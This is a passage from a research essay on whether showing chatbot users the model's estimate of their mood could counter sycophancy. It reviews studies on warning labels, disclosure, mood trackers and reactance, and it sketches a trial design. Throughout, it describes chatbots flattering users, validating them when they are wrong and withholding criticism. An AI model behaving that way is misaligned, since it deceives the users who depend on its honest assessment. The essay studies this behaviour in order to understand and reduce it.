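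The largest effect is the least informative, because it mostly confirms that people can read a chart. When people with a display made their first ratings, the chart showed the same scores that the researchers would use to mark those ratings.

The later ratings have a milder version of this problem. Karny and colleagues argue that participants couldn't just copy the answer, because they had to combine readings from a whole conversation. That is fair, but their ratings were still judged against the display's own measurement. If the display's scores were wrong about how the chatbot behaved, a participant who believed them would have counted as well calibrated.

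After asking for advice on making friends and on narrating audiobooks, one participant called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the top rating for empathy, although its empathy score had been negative on every turn. The participant had looked at the live display but preferred to judge by the replies, which did read as supportive. The paper counts the mismatch as a large error by the participant, but the score may have missed something. Only independent readers of the replies could settle whether the rating or the score was right.

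The sycophancy score raises a similar doubt. In simulated conversations, messages the researchers wrote to make the assistant more sycophantic moved its sycophancy score by only 0.06, while messages written to make it more empathetic moved its empathy score by 0.66. Either the model didn't become much more flattering, or it did and the score barely registered the change. A display would be useful against flattery only if it could distinguish between these two cases.

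The study also found signs that the displays limited overconfidence. People who saw no display became more confident that they could predict the chatbot (up 0.41 on a 7-point scale) and trusted it more (up 0.27), although their accuracy hadn't improved. People who saw a display showed no such rise. The paper reports these changes within each group, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison between the groups.

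The instructions probably made the displays look more effective than they would be in ordinary use. Participants were told to watch how the AI's personality changed and to try to form a mental model of its behaviour, whereas someone who wants help with a business plan would be focused on the plan.

### What nobody has shown users yet

Of the three experiments, TalkTuner's display was the most like a mood display because it showed users the chatbot's guesses about them, such as their age. But people know their own age and can spot a wrong guess at once, whereas they may be unsure what they feel. The other two displays were more relevant to flattery because they included a sycophancy score. Participants rated how sycophantic the chatbot was. But people can recognize flattery and still enjoy it enough to act on it, and nobody checked whether participants then rejected bad advice or undeserved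 praise.

No published study appears to have shown chatbot users an estimate of their own emotions taken from the model. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, list eleven interfaces that expose the internals of neural networks, and the three tested here are the only ones for lay users. They also propose Latent Mirror, which nobody has built. It would show people what a system has inferred about them, including emotional cues, quote the passages behind an inference, and let users suppress that inference to see how the replies change.

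Several studies come close to this question but don't answer it. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), volunteers practised supporting a client played by a language model, and the interface showed them the client's emotional state. The researchers only asked the volunteers to imagine how knowing their own emotional state would affect their decisions. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026), the chatbot was instructed to evoke a chosen emotion in the user without naming it. This is close to deliberate covert mood management, but the study was about recognising emotions, not warning people.

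Two other experiments showed people text about a chatbot's supposed inner life. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) asked 234 people to tell a chatbot about a bad habit and about a recent situation that had stirred up difficult feelings. Before the chatbot gave advice, some participants saw a panel of its "thinking" for five seconds, where the chatbot stated, for example, that it aimed to validate the user's feelings of being overwhelmed. These participants rated the chatbot as warmer (4.71 against 4.01 out of 7) and more emotionally responsive (49.1 against 35.2 out of 100) than those who saw no panel.

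The panel did not affect the advice. The researchers generated the advice with the same prompt for everyone and separately asked for the "thinking" as a statement of good intentions. One participant still reported being more willing to accept the suggestion because of the empathy in the panel. Similarly, in a study Mayer (2026) co-wrote, 188 people perceived 14.7% more empathy in a support chatbot when it displayed "inner reflections". So a panel that mentions the user's feelings can make a chatbot more appealing even if it reveals nothing about how the chatbot works. An experiment on mood displays has to separate that effect from any benefit users get from seeing the chatbot's reading of their mood.

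### The trial that would fill the gap

A suitable trial could use the business plan from the running example. Researchers would write a set of short plans, half good and half with a serious flaw, and have experts confirm which are which. Participants would first describe a recent setback, as in the study by Cox and colleagues, and privately record how they felt and what they wanted from the chatbot. They would then discuss several plans with it, one at a time.

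The researchers would build the chatbot to withhold criticism whenever it estimates that the user wants comfort. The estimate would then correctly explain the praise, which no one can yet guarantee for a commercial chatbot. If displaying the estimate failed here, it would be unlikely to work with a less reliable reading.

Participants would be randomly assigned to one of four versions:

1. No panel.
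2. A panel of supportive "thinking" that reveals nothing about the estimate.
3. A panel that reads "discouraged".
4. A panel that reads "assumes you want comfort more than information".

The second version works as a placebo. It should appear for as long as the real readings do, because some participants in the "thinking" study took the pause itself as a sign of care. Comparing the last two versions would show whether displaying the feeling or the assumption about what the user wants helps more. The researchers shouldn't tell anyone to watch the panel, but they should record who opens or corrects it.

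The outcome should be a decision with something at stake. For each plan, participants could bet up to $10, and the bet would double if the plan was one of the good ones. The important measure is the difference between their bets on good plans and on flawed ones. Suppose people without a panel bet $8 on good plans and $7 on flawed ones. If a panel lowered the bets to $5 and $4, it would have made people warier but no better at telling the plans apart, whereas bets of $8 and $4 would mean it had helped them do so.

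Participants also need to be able to keep talking to the chatbot before they bet. A discouraged user would see the same label and get praise whether their plan was good or flawed, so the label can only help by prompting them to ask for criticism. The chatbot in the trial should therefore give an honest assessment to anyone who asks for one, and the researchers should count how many people in each group ask.

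The trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d between two groups, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Detecting an effect as large as the 0.36 in the multi-turn study would require about 120 people per group. But participants in that study were told to pay attention, and rating a chatbot is easier than resisting it. It is safer to assume an effect of 0.2, which would require about 390 people per group, or nearly 1,600 for the four versions. The researchers should publish their predictions and analysis plan beforehand, as Karny and colleagues recommend for repeats of their own study.

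Because the researchers would be deliberately flattering people who have just described a setback, they should keep the bets small, exclude anyone in serious distress and explain the deception at the end. They should also ask participants how the panel made them feel, and bring some of them back weeks later to see whether they still look at the panel.

Even a well-run trial of this kind would show only what users do with a reading. Testing whether a display puts pressure on companies would require a different study. Outside testers would measure how much a chatbot's verdicts varied with users' moods before and after its maker introduced a display, then compare the change with that in similar chatbots without one.

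## Would people ignore the display, or trust the chatbot more because of it?

Nobody has tested a mood display this way, but researchers have tested other notices meant to help people resist influence. In the closest experiment, people who saw a warning that a chatbot was sycophantic trusted it slightly less than people who saw no warning, but its flattery influenced both groups about equally. Inattention may therefore not be the main problem, since users could read a mood display, believe it and still go along with the chatbot's praise.

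### Why flattery is hard to resist

The user with the business plan would have to doubt a reply they enjoyed reading. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much people like such replies and how strongly the replies affect them. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. For some participants the chatbot endorsed what they had done, and for the others it disapproved.

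People who got the endorsement rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also thought the chatbot's answers were better, trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

Participants often called the flattering chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". That may be why knowing about persuasion tactics doesn't protect them, because the chatbot's agreement sounds like an independent opinion. In a separate experiment with imagined conflicts, sycophantic replies had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was more objective.

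The comparison chatbot disapproved of what participants had done, so the one-point gap doesn't show how flattery compares with a balanced answer. The researchers also heard only one side of each real conflict, and some participants who felt more justified may have been correct.

### Warnings about sycophancy

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, used the same live-chat setting with 2,610 people. Everyone talked to a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had told to treat the user's actions as justified. One group saw an ordinary chat window. The other three had a banner above the chat throughout:

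- The mildest banner disclosed only that the chatbot was an AI.
- The second added that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The third also warned that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

The mildest banner had no detectable effect on any measured outcome, which is discouraging for laws that rely on such notices. Both sycophancy warnings lowered trust, perceived objectivity and people's interest in returning, with effect sizes (d) between 0.11 and 0.18. But neither warning reliably made people less sure that they were right or more willing to repair the relationship.

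The warning may still have had a small benefit. The researchers had decided beforehand to call a warning ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. On people's belief that they were right, the best estimates were improvements of 0.08 and 0.09, but the data were consistent with improvements of up to about 0.2. The margins of error that Cheng and colleagues reported imply that sycophancy itself had an effect of roughly 0.6 on the same question. A warning may therefore have reversed about a seventh of that effect, and probably no more than a third.

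Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons for the warnings' weak effect. The warnings didn't change how understood, validated and cared for people felt, and flattery may work through those feelings instead of through people's opinion of the chatbot. They cite marketing research in which flattery still influenced people who recognised it as insincere. People may also have assumed that a general warning applied to somebody else.

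That last possibility is the best reason to expect more from a mood display, because the label "assumes you want reassurance" refers to this user in this conversation. But unlike the warnings, the label doesn't mention that the chatbot may agree with users who are wrong.

The experiment also gave people no way to get an honest opinion, since the chatbot's instructions kept it on their side for all eight rounds. Someone who took the warning seriously and asked how the other person might see things would probably have received more validation. The result therefore shows that people struggle to discount flattery, but not whether a notice can prompt them to ask for an honest opinion.

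*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated users who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. Those who knew that chatbots may be sycophantic became convinced of falsehoods much less often than those who didn't, but some still did. They quickly detected a very sycophantic chatbot and grew sceptical, but without a reliable source of information they learned little and stayed at their starting estimate of 50%. Likewise, someone who recognises empty praise for their business plan still doesn't know whether the plan is good.

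### Labels that people believed

People can accept what a label tells them and still find the message convincing. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read a GPT-4o message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it and others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

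The messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. About 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, but the label made no significant difference to support compared with no label. The margin of error rules out a reduction of more than about two points, or a fifth of the messages' effect.

Readers may have had little reason to resist, though. The messages relied on evidence and expert endorsement, and the researchers had corrected factual errors in them. A sound argument is just as sound when a machine wrote it, but undeserved praise has no sound argument to support it. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that other studies have found an AI label does reduce persuasiveness, but it also describes experiments in which the reduction was minimal for messages tailored to the reader's personality.

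A warning about tailoring is closer to a mood display, because it tells people that a message draws on something about them. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested such a warning with political advertisements from Facebook. They chose participants who scored especially high or low on the personality trait openness to experience, and used a language model to find advertisements that would appeal to each group.

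Each participant rated the persuasiveness of fifteen advertisements on a five-point scale. Ten matched the participant's personality and five didn't. Five of the matching ones came with a pop-up that covered the advertisement until the participant closed it, so nobody could overlook it. In the later studies, its text included a statement that the advertisement seemed to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you".

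| Study | Participants | Advantage of matching advertisements | Reduction with the pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 0.215 | 0.026 |
| 2a | 432 | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| 2b | 669 | 0.171 | 0.063 |

Only the last reduction was statistically significant, and only narrowly. Carrella and colleagues treated any change smaller than 0.126 as equivalent to zero, so they concluded that all three reductions were too small to matter. That margin is generous, because a pop-up in Study 2a could have removed more than four-fifths of the advantage and still counted as equivalent to zero. The warning didn't eliminate the advantage in these studies, but it may have reduced it.

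Some participants may have taken the pop-up as confirmation that the advertisement suited them. Similarly, a user who sees a mood label could assume that because the chatbot detected their discouragement, its advice must be right for them. The studies also measured how persuasive people found the advertisements, not what they did afterwards.

Helping people spot targeting is easier. *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* found that people who had learned about their own personality were better at identifying advertisements aimed at it. The experiment didn't test whether they were also better at resisting those advertisements.

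### Why notices fade

These experiments were all short, but people might see a mood display every day. People tend to pay less attention to a repeated notice, which researchers call habituation, because they stop learning anything new from it. If the same banner appears above good and bad answers, users can't use it to tell the answers apart, so they gain nothing by rereading it. On web pages, habituation leads to banner blindness, in which people's eyes skip the places where banners usually appear.

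Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, tested whether people overlook AI disclaimers the way they overlook banner ads. Fifty-two people each rated about ten short passages of advice on finance, medicine or AI, some with a disclaimer and some without. For the passages about AI, people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.11 out of 5 when it appeared at the top, and at 3.12 when there was no disclaimer.

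This is weak evidence. The disclaimer's position had no significant effect overall, and the study didn't track attention over time. The people who gave a nonexistent disclaimer a score of 3.12 may have misunderstood the question.

A mood label has an advantage over a fixed disclaimer because it can change. But someone who mostly asks for recipes and spreadsheet formulas might see "neutral" for weeks. By the time they paste in a business plan, they would have little reason to look at the display. False alarms would give them even less reason to look.

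### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can also change how an adviser behaves. The best-known demonstration is an experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), with full results in Cain's dissertation of the same name. The 147 students in the experiment were either estimators or advisers. Estimators briefly saw each of six jars of coins from about three feet away and guessed its value, earning more for accurate guesses. Advisers examined each jar closely and gave an estimator a written suggestion.

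In one condition, advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate. In the other two, they earned more when the guess was too high. In only one of those two conditions, a note in large type under the suggestion disclosed this. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | Shared interest in accuracy | Conflict, undisclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
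| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4.00, but the gap between those suggestions and the estimators' guesses grew by only about $2.50. So estimators discounted the advice more, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their guesses in the last column were almost exactly right on average, yet individual errors were larger because the guesses varied more.

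Cain and colleagues give two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who expects listeners to discount the advice may exaggerate to make up for it. Disclosure may also ease the adviser's conscience because the listener has been warned, which they call moral licensing. Cain describes a second experiment in which 261 people advised on or estimated the prices of houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested about $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it.

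Later evidence supports the finding about advisers better than the finding about listeners. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) published further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, and Sah (2019) repeated the main one. Advisers again gave more biased advice with disclosure, but Sah found little or no sign that listeners became less accurate. Another experiment, *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, found no moral licensing, since advisers didn't consider deception more acceptable after disclosure. They also didn't expect listeners to react much to the disclosure.

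A chatbot earns no commission, so any moral licensing would have to happen in the company behind it. Employees who decide how warm the chatbot should be might worry less about flattery if users can see the mood display next to it. The company might also point to the display when someone complains.

Training on users' ratings could lead the chatbot to exaggerate without anyone planning it. Suppose users who see the label take a fifth off any praise. Praise at a strength of 8 out of 10 would then feel like 6.4, and the chatbot would have to go up to 10 to produce the old effect (10 × 0.8 = 8). Training would push it toward stronger praise if users give higher ratings to praise that feels stronger, but toward milder praise if they mark down any that looks excessive. Nobody has tested which would happen.

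### Looking candid

Admitting a bias can make an adviser seem honest. Taha and Petrocelli (2015), in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, suggest that people don't discount advice from someone with a conflict of interest enough, partly because they take the disclosure as a sign of trustworthiness. In their experiment, people discounted the advice more when advisers also had to say that the law required the disclosure, presumably because people no longer gave them credit for volunteering it.

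One of Todkar's participants reacted the same way to an AI disclaimer, saying it made the AI seem aware of its limitations and increased their confidence. The chart in *Neural Transparency* may have raised trust too. But the explicit warnings in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues lowered trust, so the wording probably matters. A mood label such as "Discouraged, seeking reassurance" seems more likely to raise trust than a warning such as "It may agree with you when you are wrong." The warning points out a fault, while the label sounds like something an attentive friend would notice, and people already find chatbots warmer when a panel mentions their feelings.

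A company could reduce this effect by naming the consequence as well as the mood, as in "may be leaving out criticism because you seem discouraged". If a law ever required mood displays, the label could also mention the requirement.

Lower trust doesn't always make people less compliant, either. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments showing that disclosing a conflict of interest could reduce trust in the advice while increasing the pressure to follow it, because people felt obliged to help the adviser. Few users would feel obliged to help a chatbot that reviews business plans. Some might feel that way about a companion app if a label revealed that the companion was trying to keep them talking and they took this to mean it would miss them.

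### Remedies for inattention

The display could stay hidden until the chatbot's estimate of the user's mood shifts by more than a set amount. With fewer alerts, users should get used to them more slowly, though no experiment has run long enough to check. Carrella and colleagues tested pop-ups that appeared only on matching advertisements, and people found those advertisements nearly as persuasive as before. Karny and colleagues tested a live display that also flagged sharp changes, but they didn't measure the flag's effect separately.

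Such an alert would also miss steady flattery. The user with the business plan mentions the hurtful criticism in their first message, so the estimate may be "discouraged" from the start and never change sharply. The display would need a second trigger, such as a user asking for a verdict when the chatbot already reads them as discouraged.

A button beside the label could let users request a blunt answer with one click, giving them a way to act on the reading that the sycophancy warnings did not. No published trial appears to have tested such a button beside a mood reading. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models became more sycophantic as users expressed more certainty, and that "I believe" produced more sycophancy than "the user believes". These results suggest that, besides adding "be blunt" to the conversation, the button could restate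 the question in neutral terms, turning "I'm convinced this plan will work" into a request to assess a plan by an unnamed author.

The button would help only people who suspect they need it. Many participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues already thought the flattering chatbot was honest and would have had no reason to press it. A company could instead have the chatbot ask, before it gives a verdict, whether the user wants encouragement or an assessment. People would probably tire of that question too if it came up in every conversation.

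The chatbot could show two replies side by side, one written normally and one written without its estimate of the user's mood. The simplest way to get the second is to submit the plan in a new conversation that leaves out the friend's criticism, which users can already do themselves. A developer with access to the model's activations could also try to remove the estimate by steering.

This remedy has the best support from research on human advisers. In the last of their 2011 experiments, Cain and colleagues found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it directly contrasted with unbiased advice. *Biased advice* found that mandatory disclosure improved laypeople's decisions when unbiased advisers were also available, but that disclosure may hurt laypeople when an adviser with a conflict of interest happens to give unbiased advice. A second reply would help in that case too,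 because if both replies praise the plan for the same reasons, the user has less cause to reject a good idea because of a label.

None of those experiments used a chatbot, and the second reply may not be unbiased. A chatbot that flatters everyone would praise the plan in both replies, and the agreement between them would make the praise more convincing. Even when the replies differ, users might choose the one they like. Participants in the coin-jar experiment earned money for accuracy, whereas someone with a new business plan may badly want to hear that it's brilliant. The display could make the difference harder to skip by showing only the criticisms that appear in the second reply but not the first. For the business plan, that might be one sentence about the revenue forecast.

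## Could the display distress people or provoke them?

A mood display could harm people who believe it. Seeing the word "discouraged" may make them feel worse. They may also resent being classified and push back. Psychologists call this reactance, which is resistance to a perceived threat to one's freedom. A gentler label might cause less distress, but it wouldn't satisfy a user who objects to a machine reading their feelings at all.

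No published experiment appears to have measured whether a chatbot's mood display distresses or provokes people. The closest evidence comes from studies of tools that estimate people's emotions from their writing or their bodies.

### The E-meter

Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, built one such tool, the E-meter, a web page with a gauge above a text box. As people wrote about emotional events from their own lives, the gauge filled and turned green for positive writing, and emptied and turned red for negative writing.

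In a pilot reported in *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018) told 12 people that an algorithm was assessing how positive or negative their writing was, but the gauge moved at random. The median participant called it "slightly accurate". Many tested it by typing happy or sad words, and some made excuses for its mistakes. One wrote, "I did not give it enough to work with". Three seemed to believe that it could detect feelings that their words did not express. Twelve people are too few for reliable percentages, but the pilot shows that people can accept a baseless reading of their own mood.

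*Accurate, Fair, and Explainable* (Springer, 2019) describes a working version, trained on 6,249 diary entries whose writers had rated their own moods. Its average error was about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Some people saw only the gauge, while others also saw each word coloured by the emotion the algorithm associated with it.

Springer asked 41 people how accurate the E-meter was, on a scale from 1 to 7. Let V be the gap, also in points on a seven-point scale, between how positive people thought their writing was and how positive they thought the meter had judged it. The fitted results were

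gauge only: accuracy = 6.99 − 1.74V

gauge and coloured words: accuracy = 5.59 − 0.68V

When the meter agreed with people (V = 0), the coloured words lowered their rating of it from about 7.0 to 5.6. When it was three points off, the words raised the rating from about 1.8 to 3.6. The lines for ratings with and without the words cross at a gap of about 1.3 points. So the explanation reassured people who thought the meter was wrong but bothered people who had been satisfied with it.

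People in the second group had noticed small errors that the gauge alone would have hidden. One had written "I was not thrilled", and the algorithm counted "thrilled" as very positive. Others objected that it treated "I" as slightly negative, although Springer cites research that links heavy use of "I" to depression and low mood. So a display can look wrong to users even when it has picked up a real pattern.

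In another experiment, 53 people saw the coloured words at three points in each of two writing sessions. They looked longest the first time. They also looked about 7% longer for each point by which the gauge differed from their own view. People seem to want an explanation when a tool is new to them or surprises them.

These studies measured accuracy, trust and attention, but not distress. Springer also screened out people with poor mental health because an ethics panel wanted to exclude anyone who might find the writing task upsetting. The results therefore provide little evidence about the people most likely to be hurt by a mood reading.

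### How a reading can change a feeling

Hollis and colleagues (2018), in *On Being Told How We Feel*, tested whether telling people how they feel changes how they feel. They gave 64 people feedback from a sensor that measures electrodermal activity, the moisture of the skin. This moisture rises with bodily arousal, which can accompany either excitement or fear. The researchers told one group that the readings showed they were "stressed" and another that the readings showed they were "alert and engaged". They gave a third group no interpretation.

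The descriptions significantly changed what people thought they felt. Some participants overrode their own judgement because they believed the system had special access to their emotions. Many feelings are vague enough that a confident label can decide how people interpret them. A user whose friend has criticised their business plan might be hurt, annoyed and curious at once, and the label "discouraged" would direct their attention to the hurt.

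A chatbot could make this worse by taking repeated readings. Suppose that a user's discouragement is 4 out of 10, that the display always overstates it by 3 points, and that each reading moves the user's feeling a fifth of the way towards the displayed number. The first display shows 7, and the user's discouragement rises to 4.6. The next display shows 7.6, and it rises to 5.2. After five readings, the user's discouragement reaches 7, the number the display wrongly showed at the start. Real feelings would probably not rise so steadily, because other events also affect people's moods and some users would reject the reading.

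The same process would make a display look more accurate than it is. After the first reading in this example, the gap between the display and the user's feeling has shrunk from 3 points to 2.4. For this reason, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, hid their emotional support chatbot's numerical estimates from the 19 people who used it for two weeks. The chatbot's first estimates of how pleasant people's feelings were differed from users' own ratings by an average of 1.2 points on a nine-point scale. Its estimates of arousal, or intensity, correlated only weakly with people's ratings (0.24), and eight participants described cases where it misjudged intensity. A display built on such estimates might correctly show that someone is upset but exaggerate how upset they are.

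### Steps, sleep and stress

Researchers have also given people false feedback about their health. In *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets* (2023), Zahrt, Evans and colleagues gave 162 people an Apple Watch for five weeks. After a week without feedback, some saw their true step count and others saw one 40% too low or too high. Those who saw the low count had more negative feelings, lower self-esteem and higher blood pressure than those who saw the true count, although they hadn't walked any less. Inflated counts had very little effect.

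If mood readings affect people the way step counts do, a display that wrongly showed sadness could harm them more than an equally wrong cheerful reading would help. But Zahrt and colleagues measured many outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, and they call their results preliminary. A low step count also differs from a reading of discouragement because it implies that someone has failed to do something healthy.

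Other results are less worrying. In *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022) gave 54 healthy sleepers a falsely good or bad sleep score, and the bad score did not leave people's minds more active before sleep. In a Canadian survey, *Sleep, Health Care–Seeking Behaviors, and Perceptions*, about 44% of people who used wearable sleep trackers said the device had improved their stress levels, and about 4% said it had made them worse. But people who are upset by a tracker may stop wearing it, so a survey of users would miss some of them.

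*On Being ‘Fitter, Happier, and More Productive’* (Hollis, 2018) reports a 21-day study of a mood-tracking app. Earlier research had suggested that people who try to be happier can end up less happy, so Hollis told some users that the app's goal was a more positive mood and others that it was self-knowledge. A comparison group didn't use the app. Well-being did not differ significantly between the groups. Users with the self-knowledge goal felt more successful and were more engaged, which is a reason to present a mood display as information rather than as a score to improve.

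The app's users entered their moods themselves, however. That may be a very different experience from having a chatbot announce them.

### Naming a feeling and being told one

Putting a feeling into words, which psychologists call affect labelling, can make the feeling less intense. In *Putting Feelings Into Words* (2007), Lieberman and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at faces showing strong emotions. The amygdala, a region involved in responding to threats, was less active when participants chose a word for the emotion than when they chose a name that matched the pictured person's gender.

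This finding does not show that a display reading "discouraged" would calm anyone. The participants labelled emotions on other people's faces, and reduced amygdala activity doesn't necessarily mean they felt better. They also chose the word themselves. Choosing a word for your own feeling involves examining the feeling and comparing words until one fits. A display supplies the word without that process. It also has the apparent authority of a machine, which led some of Hollis and colleagues' participants to abandon their own view.

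The designer Daria Koshkina says in Nightingale's *Data Visualization & Affective Computing* that the "priming and forcing" is a reason to avoid discussing emotions with AI. Koshkina praises the app How We Feel, which lets users choose from hundreds of emotion words.

Being told what they feel can still help people who can't name it. In the study by Quan and colleagues, 14 of the 19 participants described times when the chatbot identified a feeling or its cause without their naming the emotion. One valued being shown what was responsible for an emotion she couldn't name. But this happened in conversation, where the chatbot asked questions and people could refine its interpretation. Moods fell by about 0.3 points on average over sessions in which people reported feeling poorly understood and corrected the chatbot, compared with a rise of about 0.6 in other sessions. The misunderstanding may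 have caused the difference, or people may have found more fault with the chatbot on bad days.

A mood display could borrow from both approaches by asking users to choose a word before it reveals the chatbot's. Chandrasekaran et al. (2025) built a tool for students, EmotionStream, that also combines an algorithm's readings with users' own reports. Choosing first would keep the chatbot's label from influencing users' answers, although few would want to fill in a form before every reply.

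### Reactance

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance in 1966. It assumes that people believe they are free to act, think and feel in certain ways. When something threatens one of these freedoms, they become motivated to restore it, and the motive is stronger if the freedom matters to them or the threat is severe. They may do what someone discouraged, want it more than before, or turn against whoever made the threat.

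Supporters of the display are counting on some reactance, expecting that users who realise a chatbot is trying to manage their mood will want to make up their own minds. But the display itself can seem like the threat, because it presents a reading of something that people expect to decide for themselves or keep private. Several TalkTuner participants were uncomfortable with a chatbot's guesses about things much less intimate than mood. Hollis also reports that participants in earlier research worried about stress trackers "pressuring" them not to feel a certain way.

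In the main study of *Emotionally Aware Moderation*, Su, Zierau and colleagues (2025) had 103 people take part in a simulated online discussion about abortion. Some had a dashboard showing the emotional tone of their own messages, some had one showing the tone of other people's, and the rest had none. The dashboards made people more aware of their emotions and reduced hate speech, but people also expressed more anger, fear and sadness. Reactance could explain that increase. Or people may have become more willing to say "this makes me angry" instead of insulting someone, which would be an improvement. Su and colleagues call the effects modest.

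Reactance to a mood display could take at least three forms, each of which can also have other causes.

**Rejecting good advice along with flattery.** An annoyed user might dismiss everything the chatbot says about the business plan, including a sound warning about the revenue forecast. The experiment on sycophancy warnings can't show how likely this is, because Ibrahim and colleagues told their one-sided chatbot not to suggest actions unless asked, so participants had little good advice to reject. The E-meter studies are more suggestive. One person preferred the plain gauge because the coloured version had marked "isolated", their most negative thought, as unimportant: "I couldn't get past that." This person was reacting to an error rather than defending their freedom, but their response shows how one bad label can outweigh everything else on the screen.

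**Leaving the service.** The sycophancy warnings made people slightly less interested in using the chatbot again. If a companion app is exploiting someone's loneliness, leaving may be the best outcome. But a user who leaves because of the display rather than the flattery will probably choose a chatbot that reads moods without showing its readings. A company that introduced the display voluntarily could lose customers to one that hadn't.

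Seventeen of the 41 people in Springer's experiment said they had changed their writing to influence the E-meter. Some may have been curious or trying to get an accurate reading. With a chatbot, though, the changed text would also affect the advice. Someone who wants the display to stop showing "distressed" might leave out the worst part of their week, and the chatbot would then respond to a milder problem than the one they have.

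People adapt to a chatbot's reading even when they can't see it. One of Quan and colleagues' participants softened her wording because the chatbot took her emotions as "way too extreme". Another learned to state outright how intense their feelings were, which is a better way to correct a misreading. A display with a correction button would make correcting misreadings easier, and might provoke less reactance because users could overrule the reading.

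### Who would bear the cost

An average effect near zero could hide serious harm to a few people. Researchers often exclude such people from their studies, for good reasons. Springer screened participants, and Quan and colleagues accepted only people who weren't receiving psychological or psychiatric treatment.

The studies that Hollis reviews give some reason for concern about people with mood disorders. In one, people with bipolar disorder who used an app only to monitor their moods had more depressive symptoms afterward than a comparison group. In another, people with depression who recorded their mood by text message every day reported declining moods. These people rated themselves, so choosing your own word for a feeling isn't always soothing either. Repeatedly checking a low mood may keep attention on it. *Mindfulness-based stress reduction training supplemented with physiological signals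 from smartwatch* similarly concludes that awareness of bodily signals may not improve well-being unless people can accept those signals without worrying.

For someone in crisis, a label such as "severe distress, 91%" would offer no help and might suggest that the situation was hopeless. The chatbot should instead say in plain words that it is worried, which also discloses its inference, and tell the person how to reach someone who can help.

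People with delusions about being watched may already believe that machines are reading their minds, and a display would confirm that a machine is at least estimating their feelings. In the first E-meter pilot, three people with no known delusions believed a random gauge could see into them. Clinical researchers should study how such a display affects people with paranoia before any company switches it on for everyone.

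Adolescents are still learning to interpret their emotions, so they may be more likely than adults to accept a chatbot's reading of their mood. *Prevention and early intervention of depression in young people*, a review covering ages 14 to 20, found limited evidence even on phone-based mood tracking, in which young people report their own feelings.

The display would also be wrong more often for some people than for others. Researchers writing for the Los Angeles Review of Books interviewed a wide range of Americans and found very different styles of online anger: some people denounced injustice, some trolled and others held back. A model that had learned one style could label a blunt writer "hostile" and miss a polite writer's fury. The blunt writer would then see false alerts at far above the average rate and would have to keep correcting the chatbot's reading of their feelings.

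Supporters argue, with good reason, that the chatbot infers users' moods whether or not it shows them the reading, and that hiding it wrongs these users too. Someone whom the model wrongly reads as hostile may get curt or overcautious answers without ever learning why. Keeping a reading secret for the user's own good is also paternalistic, and it leaves the company to decide who is too fragile to know.

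This reply shows that users should be able to find out what the chatbot has inferred, but not that the chatbot should display it unasked. A doctor can give patients access to their test results without repeatedly telling them the numbers. For some users it would be better to stop the inference, or at least keep it from affecting replies. But a company may be unable to do that reliably, and may have a legal duty to detect a crisis.

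### Always on, on request or for auditors only

An always-on display reaches people who don't suspect anything is wrong. It also exposes everyone to upsetting readings and to the false alerts that any detector produces, and it can distract them. When Springer had 74 people try both versions of the E-meter, participants expected the one with coloured words to be more accurate. After using both, they split 37 to 37 over which they would choose in future. Thirteen called the colours distracting, although scores on a standard questionnaire showed no difference in mental workload.

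Springer recommends revealing explanations in steps, when users ask for them. A chatbot could put a small link under its verdict on the business plan. The first click might show "assumes you want comfort more than information", and a second the sentences that led to this assumption. Only users who clicked would see a reading, and they would be prepared for it.

The weakness of this design is that people need a reason to click. The E-meter's users studied its explanations longer when the gauge surprised them. Praise rarely surprises someone who hopes their plan is good, so flattered users may be among the least likely to click.

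In the earlier example with invented numbers, an always-on display protected users from 63 of 1,000 flattering replies, and they noticed a reading, right or wrong, in 300 cases. Suppose that an on-request display is right just as often (70%), and that users open only 5% of its readings but act on 60% of the correct ones, because they went looking:

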